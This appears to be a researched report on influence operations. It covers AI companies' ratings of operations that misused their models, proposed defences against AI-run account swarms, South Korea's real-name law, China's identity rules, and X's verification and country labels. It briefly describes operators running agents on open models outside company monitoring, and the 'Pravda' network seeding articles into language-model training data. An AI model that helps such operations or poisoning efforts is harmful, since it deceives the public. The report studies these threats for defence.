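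Dark Clark's forgeries had an advantage over the institute's credentials because they fitted into arguments people were already having, such as those over the Bolivian protests and the old grievances between Poles and Ukrainians. A claim that the capital is about to lose its water gives officials a reason to respond immediately, and their response draws more attention to the claim.

### What AI companies' ratings can show

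The pattern in the table comes partly from how the scale is defined. Category Four means that mainstream media repeated the material, so an operation that places articles in news outlets tends to get that rating even if few people read them. Johnson notes that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. The 2 million followers are potential readers of the outlet, and nobody has published how many opened an article by one of the invented journalists.

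The companies also have to interpret the categories. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels. It gave LKM Company's network a Two, though that network also used more than one kind of outlet. A one-category difference between such cases is not strong evidence that one had a larger audience.

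AI companies can read an operation's plans and drafts, sometimes before anything appears in public. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an operation once the material goes live, and then depends on public information and what other companies share. Platforms can see the accounts and their audiences, but usually not the instructions behind them.

Operators' own reports can't fill this gap. Dark Clark's staff claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors. In a similar earlier case, OpenAI rated a Russian operation it calls Stop News as Category Three because it appeared to have partnerships with media outlets. OpenAI later concluded that the partnerships were probably fictional.

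The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and each company can find only people who use its own models. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the *New York Times* that no company can shut down an open model that operators run on their own computers. The Iranian agents built on Chinese models could therefore have run for months without appearing in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records.

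The companies have commercial interests too. A low rating suggests their safeguards work, and reports about modified open models make their closed models look safer. These interests are a reason for independent checks, but they don't explain why OpenAI would give a Five to an operation run by its own customers.

Finally, the scale measures human audiences, but some operations may be aimed at software. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think its main purpose is to get the articles into language models' training data. LKM Company's operators designed their articles to rank well in search engines. A site with almost no readers could still affect later search results or chatbot answers, and a Breakout rating would not reflect this.

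### Inflated view counts and the US midterms

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that bots were inflating view counts ahead of the US midterm elections. False counts can mislead readers and researchers, and can distort the rankings produced by the platforms' own software.

The Malaysian platform offered this as a service. Anthropic found that the platform's dashboard let a user set how many artificial views each target would receive. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. If a post has 40,000 real views and a million artificial ones, it shows 1.04 million views, 96 percent of them false. The dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify these figures, which came from the people selling the service.

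US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that they feared agent-run campaigns would target American voters before the midterms. Meta, the *New York Times*, Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings before the vote, so their findings don't cover what fake accounts did in the final weeks before it. The Iranian agents were active in the first half of the year, well before most people voted. Bogus Bylines dealt mostly with the war and less with American politics.

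Congressional races can be very close, so even a small effect could matter in one. To measure it, researchers would need a platform's list of the fake accounts and a survey of voters who could have seen their posts, both of which Eady and colleagues had for 2016.

### Whether supply was ever the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that influence operations never lacked material. Ben Nimmo made this case in May 2024, when OpenAI published its first findings on operations that used its models. He told reporters that AI could increase operators' output and improve their translations but didn't solve the problem of distribution. Without a credible way to put the material in front of people, he said, "you're going to struggle getting it across" (Michigan Public, 2024).

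Much of the evidence from 2026 supports him. The data-centre network and most of the operations that Anthropic found attracted little genuine attention. LKM Company's 8,913 articles are a particularly good test of whether volume helps content spread. If each article had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of spreading beyond the network, there was about a 99 percent chance that at least one would. Anthropic found no sign that any did. Articles from the same obscure sites don't have independent chances, but this fits the sceptics' argument that publishing more articles doesn't make the sites less obscure.

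Linvill told NPR that AI gave the operators behind the Iranian articles language that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. His comments suggest that good writing helps articles spread when an editor decides what gets published. Almost 100 well-written articles sent to other people's publications spread further than thousands on LKM Company's own sites.

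The operation may not have needed AI. Russian military intelligence placed articles under the invented name "Alice Donovan" years before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI says that both operations in its October report closely resembled complex ones from before AI. But AI reduces the need to pay fluent English writers.

AI can also replace other kinds of labour that used to limit an operation. In the Central African Republic, the operator had Claude write job descriptions, contracts and a system for scoring employees' articles. The Iranian agents opened and maintained their own accounts. Persuasion experiments suggest that AI can hold a political conversation better than most people, but it still has to find people willing to talk to it.

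The sceptics are therefore right that posting more achieves very little by itself. Their argument is weaker against uses of AI that help an operator get past an editor or keep a persona going long enough to gain real followers. The evidence for those uses is still thin, consisting mainly of one set of articles with an unknown readership and one group of accounts with about 80,000 followers.

### The proposed defences

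Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarm operations more expensive and easier to discover, since they don't expect any defence to stop swarms completely. Their main proposal is that platforms continuously monitor live activity for improbable coordination and submit the results to public audits. This might well have caught LKM Company's sites, which published the same material within three minutes, but it would not have helped against the Social Research Center's sincere employees.

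Monitoring also threatens real activists, because a protest movement can produce a sudden burst of similar posts. The researchers want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to provide a way to correct mistakes. They doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. They suggest that regulators could bar companies that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that a government could use such powers against platforms it dislikes.

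Another proposal is an optional "AI shield" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them, so nobody would lose an account because of a wrong label. However, a swarm could abuse the system by reporting its opponents. The researchers are even more cautious about defensive AI agents that would post openly labelled replies, because a government could use them to suppress dissent.

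Cutting off revenue seems better suited to the 2026 cases. The researchers recommend denying revenue to content spread by swarms, discounting fake engagement when ranking posts and publishing audited figures on bot traffic. LKM Company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri and IntelEye are all businesses, and their services would be worth less if fake engagement no longer made posts more visible. These measures wouldn't require ordinary users to identify themselves. They would have less effect on governments, which can run operations at a loss.

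The researchers also want leading AI companies to test how persuasive their models are, but these tests wouldn't constrain an operator who has already downloaded an open model. Their proposed "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profit groups and international institutions, could be more useful here. It would collect evidence from many sources in a standard form, so investigators could compare an AI company's records of what operators wrote with a platform's records of who saw it.

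Finally, they propose stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person. They favour letting people post anonymously after verification, with repeated checks because criminals can hijack verified accounts. They acknowledge that millions of people online have no identity documents and that biometric checks threaten privacy. They also write that rules requiring real identities may deter bots but endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely.

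## South Korea's real-name law and China's identity rules

From July 2007 to August 2012, people in South Korea had to prove their identity before they could comment on the country's most popular websites. The requirement, known as the real-name law, still let them post under a nickname. It is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on identity checks, because it began on a known date and covered only sites above a certain size. Its effect on abusive comments was small or uncertain, and it didn't stop South Korea's intelligence service from running fake commenters. China requires similar checks and has kept adding to them.

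### How the law worked

The law was meant to reduce abuse, not to catch influence operations. South Korea had already required identity checks on election forums since 2005. Politicians of both main parties supported a wider law after several celebrities killed themselves, allegedly because of malicious comments (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*).

The law first applied to web portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and to news sites with at least 200,000, according to the ruling that ended it, the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2012). It covered 35 websites in 2007. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, which raised the number to 153. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine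 of up to 30 million won (about $26,000).

Sites could check identity by digital certificate, by fax or in person, but most relied on credit-rating agencies. These typically matched a user's name to the resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. The site had to keep the identity records until six months after the post came down. If the site allowed nicknames, other readers saw only the nickname.

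The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, didn't apply the law to blogs, members-only sites or social networks, which it considered private. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) confirms that Facebook and Twitter were exempt but lists Cyworld, a South Korean social network, among the services covered.

### Effects on abusive comments

The two leading portals, Naver and Daum, began a trial of identity checks on July 1, 2007. Later that month the Taliban kidnapped 23 South Koreans in Afghanistan. *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* (Kim, 2007) reported that users flooded the portals with abuse, including calls to execute the hostages.

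The regulator's own study found that the law reduced malicious comments by 0.9 percent, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Poynter (2012). This probably means percentage points, but the drop is small either way. If 14 percent of comments had been malicious, a fall of 0.9 points would still leave 13.1 percent.

In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) found a larger effect on one forum. They collected about two million posts from a portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, and a smaller set from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They searched the posts for 34 swear words and compared the 60 days before and after the law with the same periods in 2006.

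| Forum | Year | Posts with swear words, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 2007 (law introduced) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames | 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names | 2007 (law introduced) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names | 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, swearing fell by 1.45 points in 2007 after rising by 0.73 points in the same period of 2006. The 2.18-point difference between these changes is an estimate of the law's effect. But swearing on the real-name forum fell by 1.71 points in 2006, when there was no new law, so changes of this size also happen for other reasons. The second half of 2007 also led up to a presidential election, which changed what people were arguing about.

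The law may also have changed less than its name suggests, because most large South Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, so existing members didn't have to do anything new. If the law did reduce swearing on the portal, it may have done so by reminding people that the authorities could trace them.

Cho and Kim also followed individuals who had sworn in the month before the law. Those who posted only once that month became less likely to swear again, while the most frequent posters became more likely to do so. Yet frequent posters as a group swore less after the law. Some abusive users may have left and politer ones arrived, which could explain the difference.

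In December 2011 the regulator announced that it would drop the law, and some news sites stopped enforcing it early. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared 13,219 political comments posted on 26 news sites during the two weeks before the April 2012 general election. On sites that still checked identities, 18.1 percent of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5 percent on the others.

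The difference remained after Cho and Kwon matched commenters by how much they wrote. However, only 5 of the 26 sites still ran the checks, and they did so by choice. Their readers may have been angrier, so the comparison doesn't show that identity checks cause abuse, but it does make a strong deterrent effect unlikely.

A better test would compare sites just above the size threshold with similar sites just below it. None of these studies did this.

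Researchers also disagree about whether the law discouraged people from posting. In *인터넷 실명제* (Son and Jeong, 2019), a published debate about the real-name system, the lawyer Son Ji-won cites a study in which the number of people posting fell to about a third. Cho and Kim point out that this study covered only ten days on either side of the law. On the nickname forum they studied, people posted less in the first 60 days, but the number of posters didn't fall, and over six months both posting and the number of posters rose well above their earlier levels. These totals can't show whether particular people, such as critics of the government, stopped writing.

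### YouTube's refusal and the stolen data

When the government lowered the threshold in 2009, the law began to apply to YouTube. Google declined to collect users' identities and instead blocked people in South Korea from uploading videos or leaving comments, according to ETNews. Users could get around the block by setting their account to another country. Domestic companies had no such option, so the law put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

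In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran Cyworld and the portal Nate, and stole the personal details of a reported 35 million people in a country of about 50 million. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. The law obliged large sites to keep identity records and made it harder for them to switch to a system that collected less. It was not the only reason the company held the data, because large sites had asked for registration numbers before 2007.

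Theft also weakens the identity check, because someone with another person's name and registration number can post as that person, and the site will record the wrong identity. A stolen registration number is harder to replace than a stolen password.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Media Today, an online news company, challenged the law, as did three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. On August 23, 2012, all eight judges ruled the law unconstitutional. Like the US Supreme Court, they treated anonymous speech as part of freedom of expression.

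The judges assessed whether the law was a proportionate restriction on a basic right, using a test with four parts that must all be met. They accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable means of achieving it. But they found that the law restricted the right more than necessary and that its harms outweighed its benefits.

The court held that the law was unnecessary because the authorities could already trace offenders through their internet addresses, order sites to remove illegal posts and punish the writers. The law also applied to everyone, whatever they wrote, and sites had to keep a user's details for as long as the post stayed up, possibly forever. The judges objected that this treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers for the convenience of investigators.

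The court weighed the law's benefits against its harms and noted that the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Users could move to foreign sites, while foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't comment at all. People who weren't sure which opinions were illegal might stay silent. The judges considered anonymity especially valuable to people without power or status, because it lets them criticise the government and the majority without fear of pressure.

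The regulator had argued that the law didn't restrict anonymous speech, since other readers never saw the real name. That argument is fair for harassment by other users, but not for someone who fears the state, which could request the records. South Koreans had recent reason to fear it. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* recounts the case of Park Dae-sung, who criticised the government's economic policy on a Daum forum under the name Minerva. The authorities arrested him in January 2009 for spreading false information, and a court acquitted him that April.

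The court's reliance on internet addresses is a weaker part of its reasoning, because if the police can trace nearly anyone, a writer was never truly anonymous. But the police trace one person at a time, after a suspected offence, while the law required everyone's identity to be collected in advance.

The ruling didn't end all such checks. A separate election law required news sites to verify the identities of people who supported or opposed candidates during campaigns. The Constitutional Court of Korea upheld that law in 2015 but struck it down in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). In *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022), it allowed public bodies to keep checking identities on their own message boards, by a vote of 5 to 4 according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional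 Validity of Real-Name System*.

Real-name rules also remained popular. In an October 2019 poll, taken after another celebrity's death, 69.5 percent of South Koreans supported them for online comments and 24 percent opposed them. In the debate with Son, law professor Jeong Wan argues that preventing abuse is kinder than letting people write freely and prosecuting them afterward. Son replies that the main portals still check identities indirectly at sign-up, yet abuse continues.

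### The intelligence service's commenters

While ordinary users were proving their identities, the National Intelligence Service was paying people to pose as independent citizens. From 2008 a group called Team Alpha posted on Agora, the Daum forum that Park Dae-sung used. *Daum Agora* describes the group's members as apparent volunteers who took orders from the service on when, where and what to post. In 2009 the service set up a formal unit, which by 2012 had more than seventy full-time officers and had hired over 3,500 civilians, according to *Cyber Troops in Networked Korea*. They supported the conservative government and attacked the opposition.

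An internal inquiry found that up to 30 teams had posted on portals and Twitter for more than two years before the 2012 elections (Taipei Times, 2017). The military ran its own campaign. Investigators said the defence minister approved an operation by its Cyber Command from March 12 to April 11, 2012, the day of the general election (The Korea Times, 2017). The command also secretly ran a news site, Point News, which cost 340 million won ($313,000). Cho and Kwon collected the comments for their study in the last two weeks of the Cyber Command operation, so soldiers could have written some of the abuse they counted, though there is no direct evidence of this.

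The law covered the portals until August 2012, so the posts there are a fair test of it. A paid civilian could pass the identity check with his or her own name and number. The check confirmed that a commenter was a real South Korean but did not show who had told that person what to write. Even if a site's staff had noticed suspicious posts, its records would have gone to the state that was running the operation.

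Twitter was exempt from the law, so the Twitter accounts do not test it. They are better evidence of how investigators can find such a network without identity checks. The scandal broke on December 11, 2012, eight days before the presidential election, when opposition politicians confronted an agent at her flat in Seoul. Global Voices' *Protests erupt in South Korea over spy agency's electioneering* (2013) reports that journalists then traced 658 Twitter accounts to the intelligence service. More than a quarter of their 237,000 tweets were about domestic politics and the election. The operators deleted most of the accounts as soon as the story appeared. The service said it had been countering North Korean propaganda.

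Prosecutors eventually listed about a thousand accounts in court, which gave researchers a confirmed list of covert accounts, something they rarely have. Franziska Keller and colleagues analysed it in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020). The accounts stood out because several would post the same text or retweet the same message at almost the same moment. They were also most active during office hours.

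Keller and colleagues explain these patterns by the relationship between employer and staff. Employees who must meet a posting quota and don't much care about the cause save effort by copying, while supporters who write out of conviction use their own words and post when they feel like it. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) found similar traces in campaigns Twitter had disclosed from many countries. On average, about three-quarters of a campaign's accounts had posted or retweeted the same thing as another account at nearly the same time.

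The conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, won the presidency by about 3.5 percentage points. Keller and colleagues concluded that the accounts had only a limited effect on political discussion on Twitter, based on how far other users spread the accounts' messages. They didn't measure votes, and their analysis doesn't cover the comments on portals, which more people probably read. The service's director, Won Sei-hoon, went to prison for the operation. The Supreme Court also upheld an 18-month sentence for a senior official who had directed the comments, according to Asia Economy's *Former NIS Comment Chief Yuseongok Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*.

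### China's identity rules

China's system began in much the same way. Users register with a phone number or identity document but can display a nickname, which officials describe as real names behind the scenes and voluntary names in front. Weibo began requiring registration in March 2012, and a national law extended the requirement to online services generally in 2017. *Real-Name Registration Rules and the Fading Digital Anonymity in China* (Lee and Liu, 2016) had already described anonymity there as fading.

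Later rules made more of this information public. In April 2022 the main platforms began displaying each user's province, or country for those abroad, based on their internet address. Users can't switch this off, but sellers soon offered to change the displayed location for a small fee. In October 2023 the platforms announced that they would show the real names of people with more than 500,000 followers who post about subjects such as politics and finance. Some bloggers reportedly removed followers to stay below the threshold.

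China's national internet ID system took effect on July 15, 2025. Users submit an identity document and a face scan to a police-run app and receive a code and a digital certificate. They can use these to register with a platform without giving it their name. The government describes the scheme as voluntary and says it protects personal data.

Part of that claim is reasonable, because the 2011 hackers would have stolen much less if SK Communications had held only such codes. But the police can link one person's accounts across every participating service, and might be able to shut that person out of all of them at once. In a Weibo post that soon disappeared, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared a 2024 draft of the scheme to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity.

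Limited evidence suggests that identity rules lead to self-censorship. King-wa Fu and colleagues studied Weibo posts from the first half of 2012, when real-name registration became compulsory, and concluded in 2013 that the policy might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects. The effect of identity checks is difficult to isolate because China also deletes posts and punishes their writers.

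There is no good measure of whether fake accounts declined. Chinese authorities still run regular campaigns against commercial networks of paid commenters, so the rules haven't eliminated them. Identity checks also didn't stop the government's own commentators, since officials in Zhanggong were posting on Weibo after registration began there. An identity rule can make it more expensive to create a thousand accounts, because the operator needs a thousand phone numbers or stolen identities, but it does little to stop an employer whose thousand staff can register using their own identities.

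### Lasting pseudonyms

A *pseudonym* is a lasting name that isn't the user's legal name. Users can build a reputation under it, which they could lose by behaving badly. Several studies have compared pseudonyms with other arrangements, but they measure the quality of comments, not the number of fake accounts, and a well-run fake persona can post polite comments.

In a 2021 paper, Alfred Moore and colleagues analysed 45 million comments on the American news site HuffPost from January 2013 to May 2015. At first, users could easily create a new account under another name. In December 2013 the site began requiring people to authenticate their accounts but still let them display a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved comments to Facebook, where most people appeared under their real names. The researchers used the comments' wording to measure how complex the reasoning was. Complexity rose when users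 had lasting pseudonyms and fell after the move to Facebook.

This suggests the benefit came from making accounts harder to replace, not from showing names. But different people may have commented in each period, since people who disliked Facebook had a reason to leave. Complex wording is also only a rough sign of a good argument.

Katja Rost and colleagues (2016) examined more than 500,000 comments on a German petition website, where signatories could choose whether to show their names. Those who showed their names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. The researchers reason that people attacking a politician or company over a moral issue are proud of their anger and want others to know who is speaking. The result undermines the assumption that people are abusive mainly because nobody knows who they are. It doesn't show that forcing anonymous writers to use their real names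 would make them more hostile, because the signatories chose for themselves whether to be named.

Visible identity seemed to work better on the South Korean news sites that Cho and Kwon studied. Readers could log in with a social media account, which usually showed their profile picture beside the comment and let others visit their page. About 10.7 percent of comments written this way were abusive, compared with 17 percent of those from other accounts. The difference was clearest among people who wrote between four and nine comments. Cho and Kwon suggest that people care more about how their peers see them than about whether a company has their identity on file. Here too, users chose how to log in, and people who planned to be abusive had good reason not to attach a profile.

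Naver later tried to make users with nicknames more accountable by letting readers see everyone's past comments. Lee and Bang (2021), in *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments*, compared Naver's comments before and after the change with those on Daum and found that Naver's became longer but not better. A public history could still help readers spot a sockpuppet by showing whether the account has ever written about more than one subject.

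## Identity data and account labels on Twitter and X

Twitter never had a real-name rule like South Korea's or China's, but it held the email address, phone number and internet address behind many accounts. In 2014 and 2015 Saudi Arabia used Twitter staff to obtain some of this information. After Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022, it began selling the check mark that had once confirmed a person's identity. In 2025 the platform, by then renamed X, started showing which country each account was based in.

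### Saudi Arabia's informants

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media organisations in the Middle East and North Africa from mid-2014 to mid-2015. According to SFist's *Former Twitter employee convicted of sharing personal data of dissidents* (2022), he met a close associate of Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and accepted an expensive watch and $300,000. In return he looked up private details of anonymous users who criticised the Saudi leadership. The data "could be used to identify and locate" users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

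Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, who left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015 and has not stood trial. The news report *Saudi court upholds 20-year term for critic, draws US rebuke* says the two men allegedly opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts, including nearly three dozen usernames that the kingdom had wanted Twitter to disclose. Prosecutors attributed most of the lookups to Alzabarah, so no court has tested the 6,000 figure. Twitter's internal tools gave both men access to the data without hacking.

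In August 2022, a San Francisco jury found Abouammo guilty on six of 11 counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. A judge later sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025).

On June 11, 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of Abouammo's six convictions, for falsifying an invoice to obstruct the FBI. He had made the invoice at home in Seattle, so prosecutors should have charged him there and not in California (Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026)). The Court ruled only on where that charge belonged and didn't question the jury's finding that he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

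### The case of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan

In March 2018, plain-clothed Saudi security officers took Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, from the Red Crescent's offices in Riyadh. He had used an anonymous Twitter account to mock the kingdom over its economy. In April 2021, an anti-terrorism court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, followed by a 20-year travel ban, and an appeals court upheld both that October. *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan* (2026), a case file by the human rights group HuMENA, lists him in June 2026 as still in prison at an unknown location.

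His family believes the informants at Twitter exposed him, and his sister Areej testified at Abouammo's trial. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi activist in exile in Canada, said he had been warned about the breach and had seen a list of activists Saudi authorities were targeting, according to The New Arab's *Jailing of Saudi activist linked to 'Twitter infiltration'*. In May 2023 al-Sadhan sued Twitter, the kingdom and several individuals in a US court.

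The link between the lookups and al-Sadhan's arrest is plausible but unproven. The informants were looking for people like him, and his account had a large following. But more than two years passed between the last known lookups and his arrest, and the police could have identified him in other ways, such as through spyware or an acquaintance. According to the Associated Press (2023), how the government connected him to the account "remains a mystery". Abouammo's conviction establishes that an employee sold users' data to a Saudi official, but it does not establish that this data led to al-Sadhan.

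If platforms required a phone number for every account to deter bots, governments would have more records linking accounts to phone numbers to steal or buy. An influence operation can buy a separate number for each persona, while a person with one satirical account is likely to use their own.

### How the check mark became a subscription

Twitter introduced its blue check mark in 2009 after people impersonated celebrities. The company confirmed who ran an account before adding the badge, if necessary by contacting the person or organisation the account claimed to represent. Twitter later required accounts to be "active, notable, and authentic", so many users also took the badge as a sign of importance. Musk called this a system of "lords & peasants" and promised to open it to everyone.

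The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) reports that Twitter began selling the badge for $7.99 a month on November 9, 2022. Buyers immediately impersonated Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, among others. The fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was free, and the real company had to apologise. Twitter suspended sales after two days.

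Sales resumed on December 12 with more conditions. An account had to be at least 90 days old, have a confirmed phone number and not have changed its name or picture recently. Staff also looked for signs of impersonation. The Commission calculated from X's figures that staff spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on each account on average. In April 2023 the company began removing badges from people who had earned them under the old system and didn't pay. A year later it gave free badges to accounts with more than 2,500 subscribers among their followers, as Fortune (2024) reported.

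Since September 2023, X has offered an optional check of users' identity documents. A user sends a government-issued document to an outside company, Au10tix, and X adds an "ID verified" line to the account. In June 2024, 404 Media reported that Au10tix had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year, which could have let an intruder reach users' identity documents. The Saudi informants had put users at risk in a similar way, by getting into private records.

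### Who bought the badge

Nobody outside X knows what share of subscribers are fake, partly because there is no agreed estimate of how many accounts on the platform are bots. The best available measurement covers a narrower group, accounts that promote cryptocurrencies. Madelyne Xiao and colleagues (2023), whose work the Commission cites, followed 2.85 million accounts over time and found that these promoters became more likely to have a badge after it went on sale. This suggests that they saw a commercial advantage in looking verified, but it doesn't show how many of them were fake or dishonest.

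Xiao and colleagues also surveyed Americans about the badge. More than half still thought it required proof of identity. Older people and those with less digital experience were somewhat more likely to make this mistake.

Scammers have taken advantage of X's paid badge. *Travel scams*, an investigation by the British consumer group Which?, describes fake airline accounts that buy the badge and reply to passengers' complaints, often faster than the real airline. The fake accounts ask for phone numbers or send people to websites that steal card details. X also ranks subscribers' replies higher, which helps these accounts get seen first.

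X says the policy was meant to reduce fake accounts, and the argument has some merit. Spammers need many cheap accounts, so charging for each one could make spam unprofitable. A former Twitter employee accepted this argument in an interview with the Commission but said that charging wouldn't deter governments, for which $8 is trivial. A thousand badges would cost about $8,000 a month, roughly the combined monthly pay of 11 Internet Research Agency employees.

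Under the new system, a pseudonymous account such as "Anonymous Joe" can buy a badge, which it could not have had under the old rules, and have its replies shown more prominently. But the owner has to give X a phone number and a payment card, and a card can usually be traced to a legal name. A dissident who pays for more reach therefore leaves the kind of record that Saudi Arabia's informants were looking for.

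### The European Commission's fine

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. The fine included €45 million for the check mark, €35 million for an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data.

The law forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission argued that X had kept the old badge but dropped the verification behind it. Anyone who clicked the badge saw the words "This account is verified", even if X had never established who ran the account. Users needed three clicks to reach a separate help page that explained what this meant. The Commission also objected that X boosted subscribers' replies without telling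 readers that someone had paid for the boost.

X's own documents weakened its defence. Before the launch, Twitter employees wrote a long warning about how people could abuse the feature. In a later risk assessment, X acknowledged that some users might mistakenly think it had verified subscribers' identities, which could give those accounts "undue influence over their civic beliefs". Yet X told the Commission it had never tested how people understood the badge.

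X replied that press coverage and its own announcements had made the change well known. It pointed out that the survey covered a small American sample and came before the European law applied to X. It also argued that the law doesn't oblige platforms to authenticate users. Germany's regulator had partly supported X in an early assessment, noting that X's help pages were open about the requirements.

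The survey is weak evidence of what Europeans believed in 2025, and the Commission didn't conduct its own. The Commission answered that it doesn't need a survey in a straightforward case. That is reasonable for the word "verified", which was false for many accounts. It is less convincing for the claim that boosted replies mislead people about which users are important, because whether they do depends on what readers assume about the order of replies.

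The Commission told X to stop calling users verified without a reliable check, explain the badge more clearly, end the misleading boost and publicise these changes. It didn't order X to verify anyone, and it acknowledged that anonymity plays a crucial role in letting dissenters speak. X could comply and still sell badges to pseudonymous accounts, as long as it described the badges accurately.

### X's challenge

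X, its parent companies and Musk filed three cases against the decision at the EU's General Court on February 16, 2026 (heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). The conservative legal group ADF International is supporting X, and the US government has announced it will join Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

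Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called the Commission's reasoning "a pretext for censorship" and published the full decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision*. The part of the decision on check marks doesn't support that charge, because it concerns labels and ranking rather than what people may post.

X submitted proposals for the check mark in March 2026, and it now calls subscribers in Europe "premium" instead of "verified". X says on its help page that the badge "does not mean that the account has been ID verified", but adds that it is "business as usual".

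In July the Commission accepted X's plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access, which doesn't cover the check mark (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Later that month Samyn and Rossetti argued in *Renting credibility* (2026), written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that clearer wording wasn't enough and that X should also change how its ranking software treats the check mark.

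### Country labels

In late November 2025, X added a panel called "About this account" to users' profiles. It shows the country or region where the account is based, the date it joined, how many times it has changed its username and which national app store its app came from.

X infers the location largely from internet addresses, using databases that record which country each block of addresses belongs to. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so X receives the server's address and may show the wrong country. X adds a notice when it suspects a VPN, and warns that recent travel can also affect the label. The country of the user's app store is a useful second clue, because changing it usually takes more effort than switching on a VPN.

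Users soon found that many accounts posing as patriotic Americans were apparently abroad. MAGANationX, a pro-Trump account with nearly 400,000 followers, had a label placing it in Eastern Europe. A fan account for Trump's daughter Ivanka, with about a million followers, appeared to be in Nigeria. Some accounts posing as American opponents of Trump also had labels placing them abroad.

These labels don't show who runs an account or why, though many people took them as proof of foreign government interference. Money is a more likely motive for many of the accounts. Since 2023, X has paid some subscribers based on the engagement their posts get, and posts about American politics get a lot of it. The labels still gave readers useful information, because a person in Nigeria who claims to be a voter in Ohio is deceiving them whatever the motive.

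The labels also made false accusations easy. The label for Motasem Dalloul, a Palestinian journalist in Gaza, showed Poland, and Israel's foreign ministry used this to suggest his reporting was fake. He replied with a video of himself among Gaza's ruins. People in Gaza often rely on foreign SIM cards, which can route their traffic through another country. A screenshot that supposedly placed the US Department of Homeland Security's account in Israel also spread widely, although the department and Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said it was false. Within days, X removed an account's country of creation from the panel because it was unreliable for older accounts.

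Striking examples like these don't give an error rate. Even a low rate could make most foreign labels wrong if few accounts are really abroad, just as most bot flags can be wrong when bots are rare. Suppose 100,000 accounts present themselves as American and 2,000 of them are really abroad. If the label correctly places 80 percent of those 2,000 abroad and wrongly places 3 percent of the real Americans there, it will produce 1,600 correct foreign labels and 2,940 mistaken ones. Researchers could measure the true rates by recruiting users whose locations they can confirm independently. To measure the label's effect, X could randomly hide it from some readers and compare how readers respond to the same accounts with and without it.

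### Iran and other repressive states

In Iran, the labels unexpectedly drew attention to people with unblocked access to X. The government blocks the site, so ordinary Iranians reach it through VPNs and usually appear to be in another country. Officials and some journalists have mobile lines without the block, known as "white SIM cards". When an account was labelled "Iran", other users concluded that its owner had one of these lines. Some of the people exposed had publicly sympathised with Iranians who couldn't get online freely.

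This showed the public that access was unequal, but it was a risky way to judge individuals. Someone whose VPN briefly failed, or who used a workplace connection without the block, might have received the same label. The label could also harm critics who pretend to live abroad for safety, by revealing that the police can reach them.

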